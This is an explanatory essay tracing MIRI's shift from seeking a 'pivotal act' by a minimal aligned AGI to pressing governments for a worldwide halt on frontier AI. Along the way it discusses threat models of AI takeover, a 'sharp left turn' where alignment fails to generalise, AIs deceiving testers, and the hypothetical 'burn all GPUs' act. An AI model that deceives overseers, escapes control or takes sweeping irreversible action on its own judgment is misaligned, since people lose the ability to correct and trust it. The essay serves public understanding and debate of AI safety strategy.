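# How MIRI's condition for success with AI changed from a pivotal act to an international halt

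## Up to 2020: success as an aligned AI that ends the period of danger

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works to prevent human extinction from artificial intelligence far more capable than people. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, and by MIRI's own timeline it was called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence until 2013. According to MIRI (2024), the founders first hoped to reach smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, because they assumed that greater intelligence brings greater morality. Yudkowsky came to think this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 the organisation turned to the problem of making such an AI safe. Twenty years later it began asking governments to halt the development of smarter-than-human AI. In between, MIRI's leaders had a fairly definite picture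 of how humanity might survive, which is needed to understand the later change.

Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its makers intend, or at least not kill people. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI with human-level or better ability across most domains, and a superintelligence is an AI much more capable than humans at nearly every mental task. The acute risk period is the time during which someone could destroy the world soon after learning to build AGI. If a careful developer builds a safe AGI and a careless one builds a deadly AGI six months later, humanity still doesn't survive. MIRI's condition for success, the state of affairs in which humanity would have survived the danger, therefore required someone to prevent later, unsafe AGIs as well as build a safe one.

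### What counts as a pivotal act

MIRI called a step of the required size a "pivotal act". The fullest definition is in *Pivotal act*, a page on the alignment theory wiki Arbital, in a version that reflects usage in late 2021. A pivotal act is an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later, the opposite of an existential catastrophe, which makes a large negative difference on the same scale. Researchers at first used "pivotal" for both, which left them without a precise word for winning moves, so they reserved it for good events that "upset the current gameboard", either by settling a win or by drastically raising its probability.

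The definition is "guarded", meaning that it is deliberately narrow to keep people from stretching it. Suppose a funder offers grants for AI safety. A paper on driverless trucks and unemployment is much easier to finish than one on controlling something smarter than its makers, and an applicant can always argue that it is relevant because unemployment slows growth, slow growth makes countries more hostile, and hostile countries find it harder to avoid an AI arms race. Even if each step is true, the paper is only one of many influences on the final outcome, and its effect is negligible. Curing cancer and proving the Riemann hypothesis also fall outside the definition, since neither resolves the alignment problem.

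Arbital uses a deck of cards to illustrate which events are pivotal. The aces are superintelligences, red for good and black for bad, and the dealer keeps dealing until an ace comes up. Chess programs and voice assistants are ordinary cards. The dealing continues however many of them appear, so the fact that companies want voice assistants first is not reassuring. A Joker that permanently stops any ace from being drawn changes the game, but not necessarily for the better, because it rules out good superintelligences as well as bad ones. A card that shifts the remaining aces from 10% red to 90% red is pivotal even though the dealing continues, while one that makes the dealer 1% slower is not.

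A card that raises the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% is also not pivotal, though the page describes it as highly desirable. This is a little awkward, because if the stakes are as large as MIRI thinks, one percentage point is worth an enormous amount. The page partly concedes this by saying that nobody would need a qualitative test if there were solid numbers for the effect of every intervention. Nobody has such numbers, and researchers who have to guess them will tend to overrate their own projects. That is a reasonable defence of using the test to filter research proposals. It is a much weaker reason to believe that only a single large action can save the world, because many one-point gains could add up, and the definition doesn't show that they can't.

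One example on the page involves uploading, which means scanning human brains and running them as software. In it, an AI's makers have barred it from modelling human minds in any detail, but it can build molecular machinery. They have it build a device that scans the brains of fifty researchers and runs them at 10,000 times normal speed. In one calendar year, the fifty would do 500,000 researcher-years of work.

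Alignment would still be unsolved at this point, and the fifty might never solve it. The act still counts as pivotal because it gives them practically unlimited time to check their work, which drastically changes their best strategy overnight. Without the upload, they would be racing the rest of the world at equal speed and would have to hurry. The uploads also would not have happened at all without the AI, whereas the paper on trucks would have been one influence among thousands.

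One of the borderline cases, a unified world government with a powerful regime for monitoring dangerous technologies, resembles the international halt that later became MIRI's condition for success. More likely candidates for a pivotal act were great enhancement of human intelligence and a limited AGI that could upload people, prevent hostile superintelligences from arising, or build the nanotechnology for one of these goals. The central question in designing such a limited AI was which pivotal act it could perform while being much safer to build than an AI that could do everything. Safety alone was not enough, since a rock with "2 + 2 = 4" painted on it is perfectly safe but can't perform a pivotal act.

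### The chain of 2017

In the "Strategic background" section of a December fundraising post, MIRI (2017) placed the act in a larger, eight-step scheme. MIRI started from the outcome it wanted, asked how that was most likely to come about, and repeated the question for each answer until it reached something people could do today.

1. **Good long-run outcomes.** Humanity works out what the best long-run future would be, for all sentient beings, and brings it about. Very little is known about what that future looks like, so anyone who rushes to lock in an answer will probably make catastrophic mistakes.
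2. **A stable period.** To avoid deciding in haste, people need time in which to improve their judgement and, among other things, to solve alignment in full for AI that acts autonomously.
3. **An end to the acute risk period.** There can be no such calm while AGI threatens a catastrophe within decades. Removing the danger therefore comes first, and the large decisions come after.
4. **A risk-mitigating technology.** MIRI expected that ending the danger would take some new technology, and thought that several plausible future ones could serve.
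5. **AGI that helps to develop it.** MIRI expected AGI to arrive before any other technology that could end the danger. If early AGI was safe to use at all, a project could have it automate a fairly small set of science and engineering tasks, enough to end the period of risk.
6. **A minimal aligned AGI.** This is an aligned AGI with only the capabilities that those tasks demand, since every further capability makes alignment harder.
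7. **A capable project that understands its system.** An "operationally adequate" project needs a technological lead long enough to spend on safety. Its developers must also know how the system breaks problems down, what each part is working on and how the parts interact.
8. **Steering toward alignable designs.** Leading researchers must choose approaches to AGI that allow this understanding from the start. MIRI did not expect most approaches to be alignable afterwards without delays of several years.

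The claim that people choose badly under mortal time pressure is hard to dispute. The steps in this chain from ending the danger to a technology, and from that technology to AGI, are much more open to question, because they leave out the possibility that governments simply stop the work. MIRI did not say that this was impossible. It called the chain its "mainline" scenario and added in a footnote that other, less likely paths deserved some of the world's resources. But the chain includes no argument against those paths beyond the judgement that AGI would come first.

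The idea of a minimal AGI rests on a principle that Yudkowsky set out in October 2017 in *Minimality principle*. It holds that, because a slightly more powerful AGI is slightly more dangerous, the makers of the first AGI should have it carry out the least dangerous plan that keeps the next AGIs from destroying the world. "Least dangerous" refers to the thinking the plan requires of the AGI, so a plan can look alarming by ordinary standards and still qualify. For example, a search for strategies within one field is safer than a search across every field at once, so a good design would make the wider search rare, visible to the programmers and subject to their permission. This focus on the AGI's thinking helps explain how MIRI's stock example could later be something as violent as burning all the GPUs, the chips on which AI runs.

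At least two people misread "minimal aligned AGI" as "minimally aligned AGI". Rob Bensinger, then at MIRI, corrected them in *Two clarifications about "Strategic Background"*. He wrote that developers should over-engineer the system for safety and also give it as few capabilities as they can. A weak system does not excuse poor safety work, because a good plan should still work, or fail safely, if the system turns out much smarter than intended. In the comments, a reader asked about building a system with a known flaw and keeping it too small for the flaw to matter. The reply was that a developer who has to rely heavily on this approach for a first AGI is probably in a really bad state.

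The demands on the project itself were severe. Yudkowsky, in *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*, a document from November 2017 that MIRI published in 2022, spelled them out:

- **Trustworthy command.** Everyone up to the governing board understands how hard and dangerous alignment is, and the board will not object if the technical leaders stand ready to erase the disks.
- **Closure.** Members share information inside the project only with those who need it.
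- **Operational security.** Not even a major government can quietly steal the code without unusual effort.
- **Commitment to the common good.** The leaders care about people now and in the far future, and are humble enough not to act on everything that seems to them like a good idea.
- **Alignment mindset.** The technical lead can invent deep new safety measures and has effectively unlimited authority to carry them out.
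- **Resources.** The project is about two years ahead of everyone else.

Yudkowsky thought a project needed secrecy and a lead because a leak or a close competitor would be fatal. He expected at least a year in which the project would have an AGI that it could not yet align even for a minimal act. During that time, anyone with the code could remove the safeguards, run the AGI at full power and destroy the world.

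According to Yudkowsky, no such project existed, and none was close. DeepMind had the resources but lacked the other requirements, and OpenAI was further behind on several of them. He did not look to governments for a solution either. The far end of his scale was a single global project with overwhelming resources and ten or more extra years for alignment, which he labelled "unrealistic". He advised against trying to create it, because the attempt would produce one more dangerous competitor, and success would put an aligned AGI under a command he did not trust. The worry about command applied to good projects too. The first limited AGI would need constant supervision and could not defend against a true superintelligence, so its operators would have to keep a veto over everyone else's use of AGI. Yudkowsky thought that if they used the veto badly, humanity could permanently lose almost everything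 of value in its future. MIRI's condition for success thus gave a few people extraordinary power, and the main protection was their character.

Bensinger told readers who had mistaken the eight steps for MIRI's work plan that the list described what MIRI would be least surprised to see happen in the world, given a good outcome. MIRI was trying to clear up its confusion about alignable designs, and was "not trying to develop AGI". People disagree about whether it had once meant to build the AI itself. Wei Dai, a longtime critic of its strategy, maintains in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025) that this was the plan around 2013. A commenter who had spent about a decade among MIRI's researchers remembers only technical research, field-building and efforts to improve decision-makers' judgement.

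### The research programme and its failure

MIRI's own work belonged at the bottom of the chain, with the choice of designs. In 2017 its senior staff concluded that they had less time than they had thought. MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* cites the money and talent flowing into the field, and also AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that used fairly general methods and went from losing to weak professional Go players to dominating the best in a few months. The shift was moderate. Staff disagreed, and their combined estimate still gave a medium-to-high probability that there would be no AGI in 2035. Even so, it led MIRI to open new lines of research, and to keep them private for fear that the results would speed up AGI.

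A year later, Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, described the aims in general terms in *2018 Update* (2018). The most ambitious was to find entirely new foundations for optimization in place of gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network. In gradient descent, a program adjusts the network's internal numbers in many small steps, each of which improves its score, and nobody designs the resulting network. Soares compared the process to evolution, which selected for passing on genes and produced human beings, who enjoy ice cream and use birth control. A network trained to score well at one thing may likewise end up pursuing something else that went along with it in training. Soares expected an AGI built on principles like those of existing systems to be too opaque to align in practice.

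The researchers also looked for parts of thinking that could be made transparent without a return to old-fashioned symbolic AI, and ran experiments on deeper alignment problems than anyone had yet put into software. Soares called the common purpose of this work "deconfusion", which means learning to think about a topic without accidentally talking nonsense. He did not promise methods that could beat ordinary machine learning on speed or efficiency. The programme therefore depended on the rest of the chain, because only a developer with a long lead would have time to use a slower method. Some at MIRI hoped the work would give them a way to approach every basic problem in aligning an AGI for limited tasks, which was the kind of AGI the chain required.

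In December 2020 Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope left in it to make it their main effort (MIRI, 2020). Progress had been too slow, given how soon they thought AGI might come and how hard they thought alignment was. Soares could not say whether the fault lay in MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory, though he still had some hope for the theory. Outsiders could not tell either, because MIRI had kept most of the work private. The cause matters because the failure would be much stronger evidence about whether alignment is possible in time if the subject was very hard than if the project was badly run. MIRI's leaders did not become more hopeful about other people's approaches. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the research, and others moved on to new experiments.

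The failure left MIRI without an alignable design to steer developers toward, and therefore without a route to the understanding of an AGI's inner workings that a minimal aligned AGI required. MIRI had also never believed that anyone met the other requirement, an operationally adequate project with a long lead. Soares and Yudkowsky still thought that someone had to end the acute risk period, and they were now searching for another way to get the AI that would do it.

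## 2021 to 2022: a pivotal act is still needed, but there is no plan for one

From November 2021 to the end of February 2022, MIRI published *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations* (2022), a series of discussions between its leaders and other alignment researchers, including Richard Ngo, Paul Christiano and Rohin Shah. In one discussion, an anonymous participant asked Yudkowsky how he would redirect the field's researchers if he could dictate their work. He answered that he did not know. The situation looked "incredibly grim" to him, and he saw no way out through hard work alone. He could only hope for a "miracle", meaning a surprise that proves his model of the situation wrong in humanity's favour. To be ready for one, he wanted to be able to run sizeable machine-learning projects in secret with people he trusted, but he did not know how to achieve that either.

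The 2017 chain described what a successful project would look like, but in 2021 Yudkowsky advised preparing for luck that nobody could describe in advance.

### Dignity as a measure

On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky told readers of LessWrong, the forum where much of this debate took place, that humanity was not going to solve alignment or even try very hard. He suggested that, since survival was out of reach, people should try to help humanity "die with dignity". He measured dignity in humanity's log odds of survival, so dying with dignity meant working to improve those odds.

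The log odds of survival are the logarithm of the odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of survival. In base 2, one unit is one bit. A probability of 0.1% gives odds of 1 to 999 and log odds of about −9.96. At 0.2% the log odds are about −8.96, so a project that doubles the chance of survival from 0.1% adds about one bit. A 50% chance has log odds of zero, so getting there from 0.1% takes about ten bits.

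| Change in the chance of survival | Gain in percentage points | Gain in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% to 0.2% | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| 0.1% to 50% | 49.9 | 10.0 |
| 50% to 51% | 1.0 | 0.06 |
| 50% to 67% | 17 | 1.0 |

Yudkowsky chose this scale to motivate people. He pictured the chance of success as an S-shaped curve, steep in the middle and almost flat at the bottom. In the flat part, people who track the probability will see their best work move it, as he put it, from 0% to 0%. On a graph of log odds the curve becomes a straight line, and they can see the same work as progress.

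The scale does not measure how much good a project does, because one bit gained at 50% adds more than 160 times as much to the chance of survival as one bit gained at 0.1%. It makes more sense as a guide for people who expect that many contributions will have to add up before any of them matters. Modest improvements that would never qualify as pivotal acts also count on it, so people had a reason to keep working when nobody could see a pivotal act within reach.

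Yudkowsky rejected the argument that if alignment is as hard as he thinks, everyone is dead anyway, so one may as well assume it is easier. He did so mainly because he expected any survivors to be people who had kept working on the problem as it really looked, and so could use a lucky surprise when it came. He added that people don't stop at one such assumption, and someone who makes three, each with a 10% chance of being true, is planning for a world with a probability of 0.1%. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center and disagrees with Yudkowsky about a great deal, also rejects betting on convenient assumptions. He writes that even if alignment turns out to be easy, a person who bets on that will probably guess wrong about how it is easy. He too recommends maximising log odds.

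Yudkowsky argued similarly against breaking ethical rules out of desperation. If safety researchers lied about how much hope there was, to raise money or keep the public calm, their words would carry no information, and they could not coordinate with anyone when a real chance appeared. He added that no extreme and unethical act would save the world, so breaking the rules would achieve nothing. But he described himself as only "relatively safe" to be around, and his restraint rests partly on the forecast that no such act would work. That forecast gives no reason to reject a pivotal act, which by definition would work.

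Given the date, many readers wondered whether he was serious. Within a week Rob Bensinger posted a clarification, which Yudkowsky and Soares endorsed. Yudkowsky's post gave his honest view except for two jokes: the title, which announced death with dignity as MIRI's new "strategy", and a closing exchange that pretended the post was an April Fool's prank. MIRI had not given up on reducing the risk, and it did not require its staff to share his outlook or his way of motivating himself. Bensinger confirmed that a plurality of the research leadership, weighted by influence over decisions, thought success very unlikely. He added that this pessimism was not entirely new, since the *Financial Times* had reported in 2014 that Soares put the chance of programming sufficient safeguards into advanced AI at only 5%.

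Not everyone at MIRI was so pessimistic. For *"Existential risk from AI" survey results* (2021), Bensinger had asked people who worked on long-term AI risk how likely it was that the future's value would be "drastically less than it could have been" because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. This includes futures in which people survive but lose most of what they could have had. Five of the seventeen people at MIRI who received the survey answered 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%, against a median of 30% among all respondents. Three of the five therefore saw roughly a one-in-three chance of avoiding such an outcome.

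Other readers objected to the slogan more than to the probabilities. One commenter wrote that, whatever the odds, the slogan was emotionally "tantamount to giving up", and that they would not fight as hard for dignity as for a future they wanted. Others preferred the card player's advice to "play to your outs", meaning to play for the cards that could still win the hand. Bensinger replied that different attitudes suit different people, and that he would not recommend Yudkowsky's to everyone. This seems right as psychology, but the card player's advice also differs from Yudkowsky's in substance, because it assumes that the player knows which cards would win. Yudkowsky thought that nobody in alignment knew what their outs were, and that people who named them in advance would mostly be choosing convenient assumptions.

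### The argument of *AGI Ruin*

Two months later, on 5 June 2022, Yudkowsky published *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect that AGI will kill everyone. He began by setting a very low standard for success. He would accept an AGI that carried out a pivotal task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He did not ask for proofs of safety or for an AI with exactly human values, and wrote that "if there are any survivors, you solved alignment". He thought nearly all the difficulty was in making it less than certain that everyone would die, and that a developer who managed that could probably reduce the risk to under 5% with slightly more effort.

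Points 4 to 7 on the list explain why even this modest success requires a pivotal act. Together they make a single argument:

1. If the leading developers refrain from building AGI, weaker ones will build it later.
2. A developer who builds only a weak and harmless AI does nothing to stop the others.
3. Someone must therefore use a powerful AGI, while few people have one, to prevent everyone else from building a deadly one.
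4. No act is both strong enough to do this and simple enough for an AI that is safe just because it is weak.

Yudkowsky based the first premise on the spread of chips and knowledge. He argued that GPUs are everywhere, researchers keep improving and publishing algorithms, and two years after the leading developer can destroy the world, five others will be able to. If all the powerful actors held back, they would only delay the deadline, unless progress in both hardware and software was "brought to complete severe halts across the whole Earth". He mentioned such a halt only in passing and did not discuss how anyone might bring it about, but MIRI would soon adopt something close to it as its first aim.

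For the second premise he used a sponge, which is perfectly safe and does not prevent Facebook AI Research from destroying the world six months later. (He chose that laboratory because its leaders openly disdained talk of AGI safety.)

Yudkowsky's example of a sufficient act was "burn all GPUs". He pictured an AGI that builds nanomachines to hunt down every GPU in the world, and he said that he did not advocate this. Finding them all would mean operating in an extremely complicated environment, which would make the AGI needlessly hard to align. He also thought the public would not tolerate the idea of any known pivotal act, so he named one that he could truthfully disown, as a mild overestimate of the power required. The example can be used to test a proposed alignment method by asking whether the method would work on a system able to shut down all the world's GPUs. Yudkowsky found that many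 clever proposals fail this test, because the method either produces a system too weak for the job or gives no reason to think that a strong enough system would be aligned.

The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise. Yudkowsky argued that if people could stop every AGI project by themselves, they could do it today without waiting for AI. They can't, because people about as capable as they are oppose them. They would therefore need a system that can work out things they could not, and such a system isn't weak enough to be safe.

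This argument is too quick, because AlphaFold predicts protein structures that biologists could not work out, and nobody thinks it will take over the world. Yudkowsky answers in his next point that the best methods for solving the problems people want solved also solve problems they don't want solved, just as a system that can drive red cars can drive blue ones. That may be true of an AI that designs nanomachines. But the argument also assumes that only a superior intelligence could overcome political opposition, although governments can close laboratories and seize chips without being more intelligent than the people who own them.

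### Many hands instead of one

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, had already argued against the idea in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (April 2022). He agreed that AGI could cause human extinction, and that if the world lets other projects continue after someone builds a safe AGI, one of them will probably build a deadly one. But he did not think the first project should therefore destroy the others' hardware, a view that at least a dozen people he had met seriously held.

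Critch's main complaint was that the intention to perform a pivotal act does harm long before anyone acts on it. A laboratory that plans to attack its competitors has to hire people who will accept hostility toward the rest of the world. Other institutions won't trust it, and its own staff will start to suspect colleagues who disagree. If it gets a powerful AI, it will feel pressure to use it before rivals can defend themselves. Those rivals, fearing for their property and perhaps their safety, will race harder and take more risks. Critch gave no historical examples, but his predictions concern ordinary human behaviour and are easy to believe.

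He thought humanity should develop the capacity to destroy hardware in emergencies, but that AGI developers were the wrong people to plan it. He argued that a company would probably have surprising capabilities to show before it had AGI, and could use them to convince influential outsiders, who could then help regulate the technology. One commenter replied that people who favour pivotal acts have usually lost hope of convincing such outsiders. Telling them that this is a job for the United Nations doesn't help, the commenter said, if they have no way to make the United Nations care.

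In June, Critch gave an example in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022). He described an "AI immune system", with a far more secure internet and a network of devices that use electromagnetic pulses to disable any equipment apparently running rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on the world, but a "pivotal process" if several states and companies each built a part. Critch considered the process safer because it would not change the whole world at once. He did not claim that humanity would manage the coordination.

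Yudkowsky responded by asking who would run this "world global dictatorship", how it would monitor every computer, and what violence it would use on countries that refused. He explained that he had said "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how frightening such things are, whereas a vague proposal only sounds milder. This is a good reply to the immune system proposal, which would need monitoring on an enormous scale whoever built it, but it does not answer Critch's point about who should act. Other people would respond very differently to a treaty enforced by states than to a secret attack by a company, even if both destroyed the same chips.

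In his longer reply to Critch, Bensinger welcomed pivotal processes but opposed stigmatizing pivotal acts, because if humanity needed one, people who had been afraid to discuss it would have to improvise at the last minute. He also suggested a gentler act than burning GPUs, in which an AGI would help create fast-running emulations of human brains. Thousands of copies of the best thinkers would then watch AGI projects around the world and step in only where they saw danger. Finally, he distinguished between making a project less likely to cause a disaster and making a disaster less likely overall. Extra steps might prevent a careful AGI project from causing a disaster but leave it too slow to prevent someone else's. Similarly, when American regulators blocked early COVID-19 tests, they made harm from faulty tests less likely but harm from the disease more likely.

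### Gradual help and luck

Christiano questioned whether any single act had to be pivotal. He thought aligned AI systems could reduce the danger in several ways at once, by speeding up alignment research, producing convincing demonstrations of the risk, and using up "free energy". This term refers to the unexploited opportunities that an unaligned AI would otherwise use to grow explosively. He expected AI to become useful for alignment research well before it became catastrophically dangerous. He thought that by the time AI could double the pace of AI research, it could probably also speed up alignment greatly.

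Christiano also thought that Yudkowsky had the politics wrong. An AI laboratory able to take away the world's GPUs could dictate a new world order, and existing states would correctly see it as a threat to their existence. Yudkowsky apparently considered this route more realistic than persuading governments to restrict powerful computers. Christiano agreed that persuasion would be hard and would need a kind of international cooperation that has often failed in easier cases. But he thought it was much more likely to succeed than Yudkowsky thought humanity was to survive at all. This is the most damaging of the objections because it requires no optimism about alignment. Someone who gives the technical route almost no chance has reason to prefer the political one, even with only modest hopes for governments.

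MIRI argued that gradual help from AI would fail when it was most needed. Soares (2022), in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*, described a "sharp left turn", when an AI's capabilities begin to generalise widely but its alignment does not. An AI that behaves well as a research assistant might then stop following its makers' goals in situations unlike its training. On this view, a plan for people and narrow AI systems to end the danger together only postpones the hard part of alignment.

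Christiano, by contrast, saw nothing in foreseeable training methods that required such a leap, because developers can keep training a system as its intelligence gradually increases. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether AI can do a lot of useful alignment work before any dangerous jump. Neither side had decisive evidence in 2022. Christiano thought that MIRI's leaders relied too heavily on an analogy with human evolution, and he put the risk of losing control to AI at around 20%.

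Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the funder Open Philanthropy, argued in 2023 that even a badly prepared world could succeed, which he called "success without dignity". Even assuming almost no growth in the field of AI safety and no surprising breakthroughs, he gave humanity a better than 10% chance of avoiding an AI takeover. He thought roughly human-level systems might be easy to align with simple measures, such as training some AIs to point out dangers in others. If safe systems then greatly outnumbered unsafe ones, they could help find a lasting solution to alignment, persuade governments to monitor AI development, or fix so many security flaws that a rogue AI would have no systems to spread to.

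Karnofsky knew of three main objections: that AI might advance past human level too quickly, that even human-level AI might have ambitious goals of its own, and that a few hostile systems might defeat many friendly ones. Soares had argued the second to him at length. Karnofsky thought each was less than 50% likely to be right. Even so, at least one of them may well be right. If each independently had a 40% chance of being right, there would be only about a 22% chance that all three were wrong. That is still far from hopeless, which is all Karnofsky claimed.

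The underlying disagreement is about who bears the burden of proof. Karnofsky regarded an AI takeover as a fairly specific event, so in his view anyone who calls it nearly certain needs a strong argument. Bensinger thought the good outcome was the specific event instead. In the exchange with Critch's readers, he compared a pivotal act to a key cut for one particular lock and denied that it was a desperate gamble.

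### MIRI's answer in late 2022

Late in 2022 a reader asked what MIRI's current plan was, and Bensinger answered for himself, with input from other staff. He recommended that groups at the frontier of AI development aim for whichever pivotal act would be easiest to align among those that would end the acute risk period. He wrote of MIRI's own plan for solving alignment that "we don't currently have one".

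Yudkowsky and Soares spent much of their time explaining their models of the problem and looking for promising ideas. If an idea had even a "tiny scrap of hope" and lacked money, MIRI would make sure it got funding, whether the work happened at MIRI or elsewhere. If an idea showed a significant amount of hope, MIRI would commit all its resources to it, as it had done with its own research from 2017 to 2020. Several ideas met the lower standard, but none met the higher one.

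Another reader objected to the recommendation, arguing that even if humanity needs a pivotal act, it does not follow that the companies racing toward AGI should be advised to attempt one. Such an act would demand exceptionally good judgement, and the reader thought these companies had shown poor judgement by joining the race at all. Yudkowsky's 2017 assessment that no existing project was close to adequate supports the objection.

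## 2023 to 2024: the halt becomes the first aim

In March 2023 the signatories of an open letter asked AI laboratories to pause training any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's latest model, for at least six months. Yudkowsky didn't sign, because he thought the letter asked for too little. In an article for TIME he wrote that learning to build a superhuman AI that doesn't kill everyone could easily take thirty years, and that nobody had a plan for doing it in six months. He wanted states to impose an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, the long computations that produce new AI models.

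Under Yudkowsky's proposal, governments would shut down all large GPU clusters, track every GPU sold and cap the computing power anyone may use to train an AI. They would lower the cap over the years, since better algorithms get the same result from less computation. Governments and militaries would not be exempt. Yudkowsky might have exempted AIs trained only on problems in biology, without text from the internet, but he would drop that exemption if it complicated the agreement.

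### The passage on airstrikes

Much of the argument that followed was about enforcement. Yudkowsky wrote that if a country outside the agreement built a GPU cluster, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He added that allied nuclear powers should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent large training runs. According to VICE's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI*, he wanted to threaten with nuclear weapons any countries that refused to stop.

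Yudkowsky rejected this reading two days after the article appeared. He had meant a conventional strike, even if the target country threatened nuclear retaliation, and he still supported the taboo on using nuclear weapons first. The headline was more accurate than the story, since he did rank preventing extinction by AI above preventing a full nuclear exchange. He conceded that treaties normally bind only their signatories and that striking a country outside the agreement would be extraordinary, though he cited Israel's 1981 attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor as a precedent. He thought it safer to announce such a policy early, because a country that wrongly expects its opponents to back down can start a war by accident. To those who accused him of calling for violence, he replied that every law ultimately rests on force, and that lawful force differs from unlawful force even when the law is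 bad.

Some readers thought the policy made sense only for someone as pessimistic as he was. One, who put the risk from AI below 20%, called it insane to bomb datacenters in a nuclear-armed country. Another answered that even a 15% chance of extinction should frighten people far more than nuclear war does. Whether the policy makes sense depends on how much a strike would lower the risk from AI and how much it would raise the risk of war, and neither reader estimated those effects.

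A MIRI staff member who had helped edit the draft later called the wording a mistake. MIRI had not foreseen the reaction, and would probably have made the meaning clearer if it had, but it did not withdraw the policy. Yudkowsky did not expect governments to adopt it. But he had a little hope, because friends had told him that people outside the industry tended to say "maybe we should not build AGI, then" when they first heard that AGI might cause extinction.

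### The new priorities

In January 2024 Malo Bourgon, MIRI's new chief executive, announced that MIRI had changed its strategy during 2023. It now had three objectives:

1. **Policy.** Make it more likely that the major governments agree to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI. The halt would last until humanity understands such systems drastically better and can keep them out of malicious or careless hands.
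2. **Communications.** Explain MIRI's view of the danger to a broad audience, mainly in support of the first objective.
3. **Research.** Continue some technical alignment work, along with research that helps the other two. This would probably have a lower priority than before.

Bourgon gave two reasons: MIRI had lost more of its hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and had gained some hope that the public and governments would respond. On the technical side, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of the staff more than they expected, and made it seem more likely that someone could build a deadly AGI with few or no new ideas. When MIRI polled most of its researchers in autumn 2023, their median estimate was that AGI was nine years away.

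The evidence for a public response was more varied. Yudkowsky's interview on the podcast *Bankless* had gone over better than MIRI expected, and his article was the most visited page on TIME's website for a week. The deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had spoken publicly about the danger. The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic had signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Chuck Schumer, the US Senate majority leader, had opened a forum there by asking participants for their probability of doom.

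All of this shows that people were paying attention, but not that any government would give up a valuable technology. Bourgon wrote that policy efforts "seem very unlikely to save us", but that every other plan MIRI knew of seemed even less likely to. He also thought the work might help later, if a serious but survivable AI disaster made governments more willing to act.

### The off switch

If governments weren't ready for a moratorium, MIRI wanted them to build an "off switch", meaning the legal and technical capacity to shut down a dangerous project, or the whole field, if they decided to. Bourgon later told Canadian members of parliament, in testimony published on openparliament.ca, that building an off switch does not mean shutting down all AI development.

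Bourgon had already proposed some parts of the off switch to the Senate. In *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum*, Bourgon (2023) asked Congress to set up a registry of advanced AI chips, enforce export controls better, and fund research on verifying whether a computing cluster is training AI. He also wanted the executive branch to explore an international alliance that would gather all frontier hardware into a limited number of monitored clusters. Governments could take several of these steps without agreeing that AI is about to kill people, so it is much easier to persuade them to build the off switch than to agree to a halt.

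The difficulty is knowing when to use the off switch. Yudkowsky had written in TIME that a laboratory might cross a critical line without noticing. MIRI also said that it wasn't building demonstrations of frightening AI abilities, partly because it would be too late by the time anyone could demonstrate the worst ones. An off switch saves time once governments have decided to act, but if these claims are right, governments that wait for a clear warning before deciding may never get one in time.

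### What MIRI did

MIRI could not impose a halt, and its tax status as a charity limited how much it could lobby for one, so its part was mostly persuasion. In the communications strategy it published in May, MIRI (2024) stated that its objective was to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. MIRI feared that ordinary political bargaining would weaken any law into an ineffective compromise. It therefore chose to be blunt, reasoning that policymakers would pass strong enough laws only if they really believed that their own children would otherwise die. Other groups were already making the case more diplomatically, and MIRI thought that many of their staff privately agreed with it.

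MIRI's main audience was policymakers and their advisers, especially those with national security experience, and its second was the general public. It planned a new website and a short book, and left protests to others. It also hoped to find a spokesperson other than Yudkowsky, whose time and energy were already limited.

Progress in the first year was slow. According to Howe's *MIRI Communications Team 2024 Recap*, the team began 2024 with two people and hired three more. Everyone at MIRI agreed on the need for a halt but disagreed about whom to address and how, and by spring the team's manager thought this disagreement was a major obstacle to publishing anything. The website missed its planned launch in 2024. In its end-of-year update, MIRI projected that it would spend $5.6 million in 2024, near the bottom of its range for the previous five years, so it had redirected its budget rather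 than enlarged it. It continued to support a little alignment research.

### What the halt is for

A halt only gives people time, so its value depends on how they use it. The obvious use is alignment research, and Bourgon told the Senate that solving alignment might take several generations. Soares and Yudkowsky think humanity should first enhance human thinking, or emulate human brains on computers, and leave alignment to the smarter people who result, rather than attempt it at its current level of intelligence. Other MIRI staff had different degrees of hope for technical work.

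Soares gave his reasons in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, from October 2023. One is that anyone who understands an AI well enough to align it will also see how to make it more capable, and he expects the gains in capability to come first. Another is that a theory of how AI minds work has to hold the first time an AI really could take over, and no laboratory test fully reproduces that situation. He compares such tests to making a man mock dictator of a town to find out whether he would abuse real power over a country, when the man knows the townspeople can still throw him out.

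The remaining obstacle is that regulators would have to judge whether an AI is safe. Suppose governments have halted AI development and several companies apply to resume. One reports that its AI rarely says bad words, another that its AI can't yet deceive people in tests, and a third that its AIs will inform on each other. Soares expects that officials could not tell which of these claims, if any, showed that an AI was safe. They would have to keep refusing applicants who had money and status, without being able to say what was missing.

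MIRI's *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023) therefore left alignment research off its list of priorities for governments. It recommended an indefinite pause and investment in brain emulation and cognitive enhancement. MIRI argued that regulators could judge emulation and enhancement more easily than alignment research because the risks are far lower and success is much easier to recognise. For example, they could test whether an enhanced person solves harder problems than before, and a failed treatment would not kill everyone on Earth.

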